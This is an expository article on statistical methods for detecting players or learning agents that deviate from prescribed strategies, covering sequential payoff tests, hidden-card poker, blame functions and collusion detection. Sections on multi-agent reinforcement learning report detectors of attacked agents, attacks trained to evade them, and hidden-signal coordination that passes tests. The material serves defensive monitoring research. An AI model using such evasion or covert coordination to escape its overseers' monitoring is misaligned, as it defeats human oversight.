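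They also tried screening the hypotheses first. The observer watches for 50 rounds without betting, keeps the ten alternatives that would have gained the most, and starts the test afresh on those ten. This reduced the average delay to 1,438 rounds for the family-wise rule and 802 for e-BH, including the 50 rounds of screening. Screening doesn't increase false alarms, because rounds are independent and the test uses only the later ones. But the observer will never detect a violation that involves only the discarded alternatives.

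All four delays are long mainly because the bets were small. The payoffs imply that a complying player could gain about 0.053 per round by switching to paper. At that rate, a gambler with λ = 0.05 would need about 2,200 rounds to reach a wealth of 300, which is close to the observed delay for the family-wise rule. With λ = 1, it would take only about 130 rounds. Large bets are quite safe here because averaging over 19 opponents makes X much less variable than in a two-player game. Choosing the bet well would have shortened the delays far more than changing the error standard.

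The alarms fell mainly on the 15 players who complied, so an observer who took an alarm as a sign that the player had deviated would mostly have accused the wrong players. The compliant players could gain by playing more paper because there was so much rock in the population. The five biased players could also gain by switching to paper, but only about 0.042 per round, because each of them faced four biased opponents instead of five. Their gamblers' wealth therefore grew more slowly.

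### Where the two kinds of test disagree

The payoff test cannot distinguish one equilibrium from another. Suppose two drivers in the game of chicken should each dare with probability 1/3, but the first always dares and the second always swerves, which is also an equilibrium. A strategy test designed for this change can detect it after five rounds at a 1% false-alarm rate. The payoff test will never raise an alarm, because X is positive in every round for each driver's alternative action and the gamblers only lose money.

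The tests also give different results for deviations that don't lower the deviator's payoff. While the opponent sticks to the equilibrium strategy, the payoff test flags the opponent, not the rock-heavy player. If the opponent starts to exploit the deviation by always playing paper, the rock-heavy player could gain 0.625 per round by switching to scissors, and a gambler with λ = 1 who bets on this will reach the threshold of 600 after about 15 rounds. The payoff test is therefore much better at detecting a mistake when someone is exploiting it. It will never detect a player who replaces one action with another that gives everyone the same payoffs.

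The payoff test can raise an alarm even when everyone has complied. Suppose two players have agreed to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Each earns 2 per round and could earn 3 by defecting. Payoffs range from −1 to 3, so after scaling, X is −1/4 in every round. With λ = 1 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the alarm sounds after 27 rounds of mutual cooperation. The test does not account for later punishment because it treats each round as the whole game.

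The fourth difference is that players who coordinate through a hidden signal may pass the payoff test, and the observer would have no reason to suspect that the signal exists. The test uses the moves that the players actually made together, so it checks only the conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the card version of chicken, each driver averages 5 per round, but always daring or always swerving would earn only 4⅔ against the same moves by the other driver.

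### What the observer has to know

The payoff test requires knowing what a player would have earned from actions they didn't take. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules specify these payoffs. When the rules don't, the observer needs a model to estimate them, and an error in the model can look like a violation. For example, if the model overstates an alternative's payoff by 0.1, a complying player may appear to be passing up a gain of 0.1 per round.

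Anderson and colleagues' estimate of how much elite tennis servers could gain depends on how accurately their model predicts the results of serves the players seldom chose.

The observer can allow for errors of up to ε by adding ε to X. Gauthier and colleagues propose this change for testing approximate equilibria, in which players may forgo gains of up to ε. The change makes false alarms less likely when the payoffs are uncertain, but the test cannot detect real gains smaller than ε. The observer should also keep λ at or below 1/(1 + ε), because X + ε can exceed 1.

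The test also assumes that the players draw their moves from the same joint distribution in every round, independently of the past. False alarms remain controlled if the players switch equilibria between rounds, as long as no alternative has a positive expected gain given what has happened so far. But the test can miss violations when the assumption fails. For example, if a player cycles through rock, paper and scissors against a complying opponent, no fixed alternative does better on average for either of them, so the gamblers win nothing from the pattern.

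### An observer who sells advice

The characterisation of equilibrium in *In Search of Lost Correlation* (Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick, 2026) also shows how much an observer can learn from less data. The observer knows the payoffs and how often each player chose each action, but not which actions the players chose together. A regulator might be in this position if it had each firm's bids from a series of auctions but could not match them to particular auctions.

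This observer tries to make money by selling players advice to replace one action with another. The fee depends on the action the player was going to choose, and it can be negative, so the observer may pay some players to take part. The players can compensate one another, so they accept a deal if it leaves them no worse off in total, whatever combination of actions comes up. Chambers and colleagues prove that the frequencies are compatible with some correlated equilibrium if and only if no deal the players would accept gives the observer a positive expected profit.

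In one of their examples, the row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left, middle or right. Both earn 9 at top-left, 1 at bottom-middle, and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the row player chooses each row half the time, while the column player chooses left a quarter of the time and middle three-quarters. The observer advises the column player to choose left instead of middle. The switch earns the column player 9 more if the row player has chosen top, and 1 less if the row player has chosen bottom.

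The observer charges the column player 9 for each piece of advice and pays the row player 10 whenever the row player chooses bottom. The players as a group never lose by accepting. The observer collects 9 × 3/4 and pays out 10 × 1/2, for an average profit of 1.75 per round, so these frequencies cannot come from a correlated equilibrium. Counting rounds leads to the same conclusion, because the column player chooses middle in 75% of rounds and the row player chooses bottom in only 50%. They must therefore play top-middle in at least 25% of rounds, and the column player would gain too much by switching.

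In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, so the frequencies of each player's actions determine how often each combination of actions occurs. The observer can then let the fees depend on the whole combination, and needs to profit only on average across combinations. Chambers and colleagues prove that play is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no such deal is profitable.

The gambler in the sequential test and the seller of advice both look for gains the players have missed. The gambler's test has a false-alarm rate and works on a growing record, while Chambers and colleagues assume the observer knows the true frequencies exactly. Their result is useful because an observer can search for a profitable deal efficiently, by linear programming, without seeing the joint record.

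One suggested way to detect collusion is to look for individual action frequencies that fit a correlated equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium. This can detect some coordination, but it would miss the drivers with the cards, because each of them dares in a third of all rounds, as they would in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The difference appears only in the joint record, where these two never dare in the same round, while independent drivers would do so in one round out of nine.

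## What if choices depend on past play or on information the observer cannot see?

Even a single player's deviation can leave that player's action frequencies unchanged if each choice depends on what happened before.

### Scoring each move by its history

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player should choose each move with probability 1/3, but lets the result of the last round influence the next move.

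| Result of the last round | Probability of repeating the last move | Probability of each other move |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tie | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Loss | 1/6 | 5/12 |

This is a mild form of win-stay, lose-shift. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) studies a strict form, in which the player always repeats a winning action and, after a loss, always switches to the next action in a fixed order.

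Against an opponent who plays at random, the player wins, ties and loses equally often, whatever they choose, so they repeat a move exactly a third of the time. Taken alone, their moves are statistically identical to those of a complying player, and no frequency test or runs test on them can detect the deviation, however long the record. But an opponent who notices the habit can exploit it, for example by playing paper after the player wins with rock, which gains an average of 1/4.

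An observer who also sees the opponent's moves can detect the habit with the usual likelihood-ratio test. The only change is to use the probability of each move given the history hₜ, meaning everything that happened before it:

M = ∏ₜ π′(aₜ | hₜ) / π(aₜ | hₜ).

Repeating a move after a win multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3/2, and changing it multiplies the ratio by 3/4. After a loss, the factors are 1/2 and 5/4. Rounds that follow a tie leave the ratio unchanged. The expected factor for a complying player is 1 after every possible history, so the limit on false alarms still holds. For a player who deviates in this way, the KL divergence averages 0.043 per round, so the ratio reaches 100 after about 107 rounds.

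Some strategies randomise only once. A driver in the game of chicken might toss a coin before the first round and then always dare or always swerve. The first move has probability 1/2, and each later move has probability 1 if it matches the first and 0 if it doesn't. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that any such strategy has an equivalent one that randomises move by move, as long as the player remembers its earlier moves and information. The observer can therefore score these strategies in the same way.

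### A test that needs no alternative

To compute the likelihood ratio, the observer must specify a suspected deviation. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a test that needs only the prescribed strategy, even if that strategy's probabilities change every round. The paper illustrates the problem with an agent who chooses among three actions in each of five rounds.

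| Round | Prescribed probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action chosen | Its probability divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The overall frequencies look normal. A complying agent would choose the three actions 1.6, 1.1 and 2.3 times on average, and this agent chose them once, twice and twice. But the agent often chose an action that was unlikely at the time. The last column averages 0.47, while a complying agent would average 0.81 and would average 0.47 or less in only about one in 300 records.

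Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use that average, which can be called the likelihood score, along with two other scores. A typicality score measures how close the chosen action's probability is to that of an action drawn at random from the prescribed distribution. A frequency score measures the overlap between the agent's overall action frequencies and the average prescribed probabilities.

To find out which scores are normal, the observer simulates compliance by drawing a comparison move in every round from the prescribed probabilities, given the actual history. These moves form a record of what a complying agent might have done in the same situations. The test statistic is the difference between the real record's score and the simulated record's score, averaged over the rounds so far. If the observer uses several scores, the statistic weights them equally.

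The observer then simulates another 10 to 100 records to learn how much this difference varies under compliance, and fits a skew-normal curve to the results. This is a bell curve that can lean to one side, as the differences often do early in a game. The observer rejects compliance if the curve's height at the observed difference is less than 1% of its peak height. On an ordinary bell curve, that cutoff is about three standard deviations from the centre, so a single test would reject a complying agent only 0.24% of the time, less often than the nominal 1% level suggests.

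Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the method on agents whose action probabilities were drawn at random for every round and didn't depend on the other player. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds for each of three settings, with 2, 10 and 20 actions. The observer assumed the right strategy for the agent in half of the interactions and a wrong one in the rest. With 50 simulated records, most combinations of scores gave the right verdict in nearly 100% of rounds.

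The frequency score alone did very poorly when the observer had the wrong strategy. Over many rounds, the randomly drawn probabilities average out to the same value for every action, so any two of these agents end up with the same overall frequencies. Adding the likelihood score solved the problem. Adding only the typicality score also helped, but the test needed much more evidence when there were many actions.

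The accuracy figures are averages over rounds, so they are a poor guide to the risk of ever accusing a complying agent. A test that wrongly rejected compliance in 1% of rounds would be 99% accurate, even if it falsely accused every complying agent at some point. The method has no equivalent of Ville's result to limit this risk.

### Parts of a strategy that play never reaches

The test did worse with agents that adapt to the other player. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used 78 games with two actions per player and three kinds of agent, including decision trees and neural networks produced by simulated evolution. The test was usually right when the observer had the correct strategy, but it often failed to reject a wrong one. Changing the scores made no difference.

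An agent that uses a decision tree chooses its next action by following a branch that depends on the other player's past moves. If the other player never makes the moves that lead to a certain branch, the observer never learns what the agent would do there. Two trees that differ only in that branch produce the same record, so the observer cannot tell which one the agent is using.

A simple example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an agent should cooperate until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If the agent cooperates unconditionally, nobody can tell as long as the other player cooperates. The deviation still matters, because the threat of punishment may be all that keeps the other player cooperating.

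A player can look for such deviations by probing, that is, making moves to see the response. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had the other player choose at random, the test became much more accurate, especially for decision trees. It remained fairly inaccurate for neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost identical probabilities and partly because random moves may not probe thoroughly enough. If a branch depends on ten particular moves in a row, with two actions available each time, random play reaches it on average once in 1,024 attempts.

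A probe designed for a particular kind of strategy can be much faster. To learn the order in which a strict win-stay, lose-shift player changes actions, the algorithm in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* plays its actions one after another until the opponent switches, and repeats this until it has recorded the whole order. This works only because the opponent is already known to be that kind of player. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy note that more general methods of active exploration need a lot of computation and restrict the strategies they can test, for instance to deterministic finite-state machines.

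Probing can also harm the player who does it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a single defection would reveal whether the agent carries out its threat, but if the agent does, cooperation ends for good. An outside observer can't probe without a player's help.

### Cards the observer cannot see

An agent may also act on private information. Suppose a player is equally likely to receive a high card or a low card in each hand, and can either bet or check (decline to bet). The prescribed strategy is to always bet with a high card and to bet with a low card one time in three. A deviator instead always bets with a low card and bets with a high card one time in three.

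The prescribed bluffs make sense if the pot contains 2 units and a bet costs 1. One bet in four is then a bluff, so an opponent who can beat only a bluff breaks even by calling, which risks 1 unit to win 3. Three-quarters of the deviator's bets are bluffs, so the same opponent would win an average of 2 units per call. A player bribed to lose might play this way.

An observer who sees only the bets has to average over the cards:

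P(bet | h) = Σ_c P(c | h) π(bet | c, h),

where c is the hidden card and h is the public history. This gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = 2/3 for both strategies. The likelihood ratio of every bet and every check is therefore 1, and even a million hands would provide no evidence.

The calculation is simple because each hand has a new card. But some private information, such as a firm's production costs, lasts longer. Earlier moves then give clues about it, so the observer has to update P(c | h) after each move. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy avoid this difficulty by assuming that the observer's own information determines the prescribed probabilities. They leave random hidden information to future work.

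If the observer sees every card after the hand, the deviation becomes obvious.

| Card and action | Probability under the prescribed strategy | Probability under the deviation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card, bet | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| High card, check | 0 | 1/3 | Infinite |
| Low card, bet | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Low card, check | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

A complying player never checks a high card, but the deviator does so in a third of all hands, so the observer has proof of the deviation after three hands on average.

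Poker players usually show their cards only at a showdown, when nobody has folded. Suppose the opponent calls half of the bets, and the player's card stays hidden after a check or an uncalled bet, so the observer never sees a high card that the player checked. But low cards make up a quarter of a complying player's revealed cards and three-quarters of a deviator's, so each revealed low card triples the likelihood ratio of deviation to compliance, and each revealed high card divides it by three. If the player is deviating, the ratio passes 100 after ten revealed cards on average, or about 30 hands.

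Revealed hands are not a representative sample of all hands, and an observer who ignores this can wrongly conclude that a complying player has deviated. Suppose the observer suspects that the player bluffs too much, betting two-thirds of low cards instead of one-third. The observer ignores hidden hands and multiplies the evidence by 2 for each revealed low card, because such a bet is twice as likely under the deviation. Both strategies always bet a high card, so a revealed high card leaves the evidence unchanged. The evidence therefore never falls, and a complying player will pass a threshold of 100 after seven revealed low cards, which takes 84 hands on average.

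To correct this, the observer must also count the hands in which the card stayed hidden. An uncalled bet multiplies the evidence by 5/4, and a check halves it. This brings the expected factor for a complying player back to 1. The corrected test takes about 50 hands to catch a player who bluffs too much, compared with about 65 for a test that uses only the bets. The revealed cards help much less here than in the first example because this deviation also changes how often the player bets.

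*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) tested what happens when a poker opponent switches strategy without changing its public play. Halfway through a simulated record, the opponent stopped making an exploitable mistake. A measure based on public play could not detect the switch. A program that pooled the whole record kept raising its estimate of how much it could win, while its strategy did worse against the changed opponent. The gap between its estimate and its actual performance grew from 0.38 to 0.51 as the record got longer, but almost disappeared when the program used only recent hands.

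### Agents that learn their policies

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of agents learns by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. Each agent's policy is usually a neural network that chooses actions based on the agent's own observations, which its teammates may not see. Without those observations, the teammates could not calculate the exact probability of the agent's next action, even if they had a copy of the network.

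Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have the agents learn to predict one another instead. After the team has finished training, each agent trains a second network to predict a teammate's next action from its own observations. The network outputs a probability for every action. The agent then calculates a normality score,

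average of log[p(action taken) / p(most likely action)],

and raises the alarm if it falls below a threshold. This is close to Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's likelihood score, except that it takes logarithms and uses learned probabilities instead of prescribed ones.

The detector was tested on two battles from the video game StarCraft II, a game of tag in which three agents chase a prey, and a game in which five agents gather food on a grid. In each game, an attacker either controlled one agent's actions to minimise the team's reward or tampered with that agent's observations to make it act badly.

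They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen game with an attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen game without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Against attacks on actions, the AUC was 1 in both StarCraft battles and about 0.98 in the other two games. Against attacks on observations, it was 0.999 in StarCraft, 0.960 in tag and 0.873 in food gathering.

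In the larger StarCraft battle, the detector caught these attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, out of a maximum of 150, with almost no false alarms. The agents there have more than ten possible actions, many very unlikely at any given moment, so an attacker soon makes an implausible move. In tag, detection took a larger share of the game's 25 steps, because all five actions are almost equally likely at the start.

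The detector did worst against an attacker who knew how it worked. In the food-gathering game, Kazari and colleagues trained an attack that did as much harm as the strongest one but was detected only about 20% of the time. They suggest that the agents' observations may reveal too little about one another, or that the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change does a lot of damage.

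### Movements instead of moves

A robot can apply any amount of force to a joint, so its actions don't form a short list. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to such continuous actions. Each agent now predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, for its teammate's next action. The normality score becomes

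z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where a is the action, μ is the predicted mean and Σ is the predicted covariance matrix, which describes how the parts of the action vary together. The score measures how far the action is from the prediction, relative to the variation the network expects.

If the Gaussian prediction is right, −2z is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, where d is the number of dimensions. The score therefore has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 in every situation, even though the prediction keeps changing. This lets the agents use a version of CUSUM that looks for a lasting change in the average score. They don't need to specify a suspected alternative, and the test looks for both rises and falls, so it can also catch an agent whose actions are suspiciously close to the prediction.

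The table shows this detector's AUC against four kinds of attack in four simulated games. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. Tag is a version of the earlier game. In World Comm, four agents chase a fifth, and in Pistonball, ten pistons move a ball.

| Attack on one agent | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that minimise the team's reward | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
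| Harmful actions chosen to avoid detection | 0.954 | 0.968 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| Random actions | 0.995 | 0.843 | 0.677 | 0.997 |
| Small harmful changes to normal actions | 0.674 | 0.653 | 0.884 | 0.581 |

At a very low false-alarm rate, the detector caught the most harmful attacks within five steps on average, not counting the attacks it missed.

Kazari and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only attacks with very little impact can escape detection. In World Comm, random actions reduced the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, which is about two-thirds of the damage done by the worst attack, but the detection AUC was only 0.677. In Multiwalker, small changes to normal actions did about a third as much damage as the worst attack, with an AUC of 0.674.

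Predicting how the parts of an action vary together was important. A simpler detector that treated them as independent had an AUC of only 0.53 against random actions in Tag, compared with 0.84 for the full version. Another detector divided each dimension into three intervals and used the 2023 method. It was better in a few cases, including small changes in Tag, but for the nine-dimensional actions in World Comm it needed almost 20,000 outputs per network, while the full version needed 54.

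### Normal behaviour is not equilibrium

These detectors for learned policies compare an agent with the way it behaved after training, so none of them tests for equilibrium. The trained behaviour may not have been an equilibrium or even a good strategy. The detectors may therefore raise an alarm when an agent improves, and they will treat as normal any fault the agent already had when the detector was trained. By contrast, the test that Kazari and colleagues designed for corrupted mediators starts from a known correlated equilibrium.

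The detectors also lack a guaranteed limit on false alarms, because the guarantee requires the true probabilities and a network only estimates them. In the 2025 experiments, the average normality scores were close to the theoretical values, at −2.01 compared with −2 in Multiwalker and −4.44 compared with −4.5 in World Comm. This is reassuring about typical behaviour, but false alarms depend on rare runs of unusual scores, which an average doesn't measure.

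Newer detectors for other kinds of team also raise the question of what counts as a success. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) uses predicted actions to find hostile robots in a team that is spreading out to cover an area. It detected 88.3% of one aggressive type, or 96.1% not counting those that failed to disrupt the task. *BARD-MARL* (2026) gives each agent in a network of traffic signals a suspicion score. In its controlled experiments, an assumed share of compromised agents determines how many the detector flags. An observer of a real network would seldom know that share and would have to choose a score threshold instead.

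Learned baselines are especially unreliable when agents react to one another. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a change in one agent's policy can alter the observations and rewards of the others. A complying agent may then face situations that did not occur during the detectors' training, and its correct response may look abnormal.

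## When several agents play together, which one deviated?

In 20-player rock-paper-scissors, most of the alarms were for players who had complied. Detecting that someone in a group has deviated is therefore a different task from identifying who did.

Identifying which player deviated is easy if the observer sees every move, knows every prescribed strategy and has a good idea of how an agent might deviate. The observer can then test each player separately, as Capitaine and colleagues do. It can be impossible if the observer sees only a joint result. If two workers share a job and either one's laziness would lower output in the same way, the observer can't tell from low output which of them was lazy. Capitaine and colleagues note that a classic 1994 theorem on sustaining cooperation under imperfect monitoring requires pairwise identifiability, which roughly means that deviations by different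 players have different effects on what everyone sees.

The hardest cases lie in between, where the observer sees every move but the deviator reacts to the other players in a way that makes its own moves look normal.

### Blaming one player for a missed target

Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying the Deviator*, study a group whose members each have a prescribed strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The group also has a target, a set of records that it is nearly certain to produce if everyone complies. A blame function is a rule that names one player for every record that misses the target. The rule has an error of at most δ if, for every player i and every strategy that i might deviate to while the others comply,

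P(the record misses the target and the rule blames someone other than i) ≤ δ.

The observer has to choose a blame function without knowing who will deviate or how. Alon and colleagues prove that if n complying players miss the target with probability less than ε, some blame function has an error of at most 2√((n−1)ε). If complying players reach the target with probability 1, some blame function has zero error.

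With ε = 0.0001, the square-root bound is 2% for two players, 8.7% for 20, and a nearly useless 63% for 1,000. In a large group, the observer can lower the bound by splitting the suspects into two halves, deciding which half contains the deviator, and repeating with that half. This replaces √(n−1) with log₂ n, rounded up, so the bound for 1,000 players falls to 20%.

These figures refer to the probability that the rule blames an innocent player, and the share of accusations that are wrong can be much higher. Suppose that Alice and Bob each choose a bit, which should be 1 with probability 0.01, and they miss the target only if both choose 1. Compliant players both choose 1 with probability 0.0001. If the rule blames Alice for two 1s, Bob can deviate by always choosing 1, and the rule will then blame Alice the 1% of the time that she also chooses 1. The error is within the bound, but every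 accusation is false. If the rule blames Bob instead, Alice can deviate in the same way, so no fixed rule can guarantee an error below 1%.

An accusation is more trustworthy when the deviation is likely to cause a miss. If the deviator causes a miss half the time and the error is at most 2%, at most 4% of accusations are wrong.

### Why such a rule exists

The proof of the square-root bound treats the problem as a game between the observer and an adversary, who picks the deviator and the deviation. Suppose first that the observer knows which deviation each player would use. The observer can then compute a likelihood ratio for each player and blame the player with the highest ratio.

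With two players, let L_A and L_B be their likelihood ratios for a record, and P the record's probability under compliance. If Bob deviates, the probability of wrongly blaming Alice is the sum of L_B P over the records for which the rule blames her. On those records L_B is at most L_A, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ L_B P)² ≤ (Σ L_B² P)(Σ P) ≤ (Σ L_A L_B P)(Σ P) ≤ 1 × ε.

The first factor is at most 1 because L_A L_B P is the record's probability if both players deviate. The second is at most ε because all these records miss the target. The error is therefore at most √ε.

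The observer doesn't actually know the deviations. But the minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that if the observer has a good response to every plan of the adversary, including random ones, a single randomised rule works against all of them. The observer can turn this into a fixed rule by always blaming the player most likely to be blamed under the randomised rule. Whenever the fixed rule is wrong, the randomised rule would have been wrong at least half the time, so the probability of error at most doubles.

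This argument shows that a rule exists without showing what it is. For a short record, a computer could find one by linear programming, but Alon and colleagues warn that the program's size is doubly exponential in the record's length. If two players alternate for ten coin tosses, the first player can face 341 situations and so has 2³⁴¹ pure strategies. Alon and colleagues know of no efficient method that works for every target.

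### Adjacent ones

Alon and colleagues do give explicit rules for two games. In the simpler one, Alice writes a bit in each odd period and Bob in each even period. In period n, the player whose turn it is should write 1 with probability μ/n, where μ is small. They miss the target if Bob ever writes a 1 immediately after Alice writes a 1. If both players comply, this happens with probability less than μ².

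After a miss, the observer adds up 1/(n+1) for every period n in which Alice wrote a 1. If the total is more than 1, the observer blames Alice, and otherwise Bob. For example, if Alice wrote a 1 only on her first three turns, in periods 1, 3 and 5, the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 ≈ 0.92 and the observer blames Bob. If she also wrote a 1 in period 7, the total would be 1.04 and the observer would blame Alice.

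The rule works because the total measures how many chances Alice has given Bob to cause a miss by accident. After Alice writes a 1 in period n, an honest Bob also writes a 1 with probability μ/(n+1). As long as the total is at most 1, his chance of ever doing so is at most μ, however Alice chooses her periods. If Alice is honest, the total averages about 0.69μ, so it exceeds 1 with probability less than μ. With μ = 0.01, the error is at most 1%, slightly better than the 1.7% that the square-root bound gives.

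### A player who steers

In the other game, Alice and Bob take turns moving a token one step left or right along a number line. Each should toss a fair coin to choose the direction. They reach the target if the token ever lands on 0, which is certain to happen if both comply.

Suppose the token starts at 10 and never reaches 0. If Bob kept it away by moving right too often, we could detect this from the frequencies of his moves. But he could also undo each of Alice's moves, going right when she goes left and left when she goes right. The token then stays between 9 and 11. Because Alice's moves are fair coin tosses, their opposites are too, so Bob would pass any test based on his moves alone.

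The square of the token's position, s², shows the observer that Bob is steering. A fair toss raises s² by 1 on average, since the average of (s+1)² and (s−1)² is s² + 1, and Alice's moves have this effect. Bob's moves take the token from 11 to 10, which lowers s² by 21, or from 9 to 10, which raises it by 19, so they lower s² by 1 on average.

The full rule first checks whether either player has moved right more than chance allows. If neither has, the deviator must have kept the token fairly close to 0 by cancelling the growth in s² that the honest player's tosses cause. The rule then compares weighted sums of the changes in s² on each player's moves. Alon and colleagues prove that it identifies the deviator with probability 1, whatever the deviator does.

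That zero-error guarantee matters only for infinite records, where a sequence of permitted moves can still have probability zero. In a finite game, compliant players are certain to reach the target only if missing it requires a forbidden move, and that move already identifies the deviator.

Alon and colleagues also adapt the rule to a finite number of moves, N, but its evidence builds up extremely slowly. In the last step, the threshold for blame is proportional to log log N, which is 2.6 for a million moves and 3.3 for a trillion. The square-root bound implies that a much better rule exists. If the token starts next to 0, compliant players have a probability of about 0.0008 of keeping it away from 0 for a million moves, so some rule has an error below 6%. Finding such a rule is an open problem.

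An observer who correctly guessed Bob's strategy could catch him quickly. If Bob always reverses Alice's last move, for example, the likelihood ratio doubles every time he plays and passes 100 after seven of his moves. Detection is hard when the rule must work against every possible way of steering.

### Players who must agree on whom to punish

Game theorists want blame functions because many equilibria rely on punishing whoever deviates. With two players this is simple, since a player who complied knows that the other one deviated. With three or more, the players must agree on who deviated. In *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022) and *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022), Flesch and Solan use a blame function to prove that approximate equilibria exist.

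In these models everyone sees the same record. Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, consider players who each see only part of it. To punish a deviator jointly, the other players need common knowledge of who it is, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Berwanger and Ramanujam prove that no algorithm can decide, for all games in which the state may be hidden, whether the players have strategies that always achieve this. If all players see the state and only some actions are hidden, an algorithm can decide this and construct the strategies when they exist.

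### When two players deviate together

All the guarantees of Alon and colleagues assume a single deviator, and they give a simple example of what can go wrong with two. Alice should choose a or b with equal probability, Bob should always choose a, and the group misses its target only if Bob chooses b. If both deviate, Bob's move reveals his deviation, but nothing reveals Alice's.

An observer might settle for never blaming an innocent player, even if some deviators go unidentified. In an earlier version of the paper, Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022) write that their proof fails when players deviate jointly, and that they do not know whether such a guarantee is possible.

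Two players can also deviate together without either one's moves looking unusual. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing rock-paper-scissors in a larger group, where everyone should choose each move with probability 1/3, independently of the others. Alice and Bob use a shared secret signal to make the same move in half the rounds instead of a third. Over 180 rounds, they average the following counts.

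| | Bob: rock | Bob: paper | Bob: scissors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: rock | 30 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| Alice: paper | 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Alice: scissors | 15 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |

The totals are exactly what compliance would produce, but independent players would average 20 in every cell. The chi-square test of independence compares the counts with those 20s:

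T = 3 × (30 − 20)²/20 + 6 × (15 − 20)²/20 = 22.5.

Independent players exceed 9.49 only 5% of the time, and reach 22.5 about once in 6,000 records.

The observer can also test the pair after every round. Matching rounds affect the likelihood ratio exactly as rocks do for the player who favours rock, so the ratio again takes about 78 rounds on average to reach the threshold of 100. Checking all 190 pairs among 20 players raises the threshold to 19,000 and the average delay to about 167 rounds.

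Testing pairs is not always enough. Suppose the moves are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a third player, Carol, always plays the remainder when the sum of Alice's and Bob's moves is divided by 3. Any two of the three players can then look independent, even though Alice's and Bob's moves together determine Carol's. To detect this, the observer would have to test groups of three, and 20 players form 1,140 such groups.

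Dependence between players' moves also does not prove an agreement. Bob may have found a way to see Alice's moves before choosing his own, in which case she is his victim. Players' moves can also become correlated because they learn from the same events. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning agents can arrive at seemingly collusive behaviour without an agreement, though never when their actions are entirely uncorrelated.

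### Collusion at the poker table

*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) measures dependence by the mutual information between players' actions, which is the KL divergence between their joint behaviour and independent play with the same frequencies. The paper reports that this measure detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that an extended version worked in poker.

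Poker is harder because honest players respond to one another's bets, so their actions are never independent. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, look instead at who benefits from each action. Their value function estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand. The effect of player k on player j is the total change in j's expected winnings caused by k's actions. A collusion table records these effects, as in this example for one hand.

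| | Effect of A's actions | Effect of B's actions | Effect of C's actions | Effect of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 |
| On B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 |
| On C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 |

A and B both lost money on this hand because of bad luck, yet each helped the other. The total impact score adds up A's and B's effects on themselves and each other, which gives −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score adds up how much each player's effect on their partner exceeds their effect on C, which gives (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33. Both scores are negative for the other two pairs. (The paper prints +2 for C's effect on A, but its totals require +1.)

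Mazrooei and colleagues had no human data with known colluders, so they created 14 poker programs, seven strong and seven weak. One pair of each strength colluded, and each partner valued the other's winnings 90% as much as its own. Other programs colluded "accidentally" by favouring whoever sat on their left or right. Every group of three played a million hands of a shortened form of Texas hold'em.

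The 91 possible pairs were ranked four times, once for each combination of the two scores and two value functions, and both colluding pairs were always in the top four. The weak colluders lost money overall, so an observer who looked only at winnings would have missed them. But accidental colluders filled the other two places in the top four, and in three of the four rankings at least one accidental pair scored higher than a real colluding pair. The method finds pairs of players who help each other, and Mazrooei and colleagues present it as a way to decide whom to investigate.

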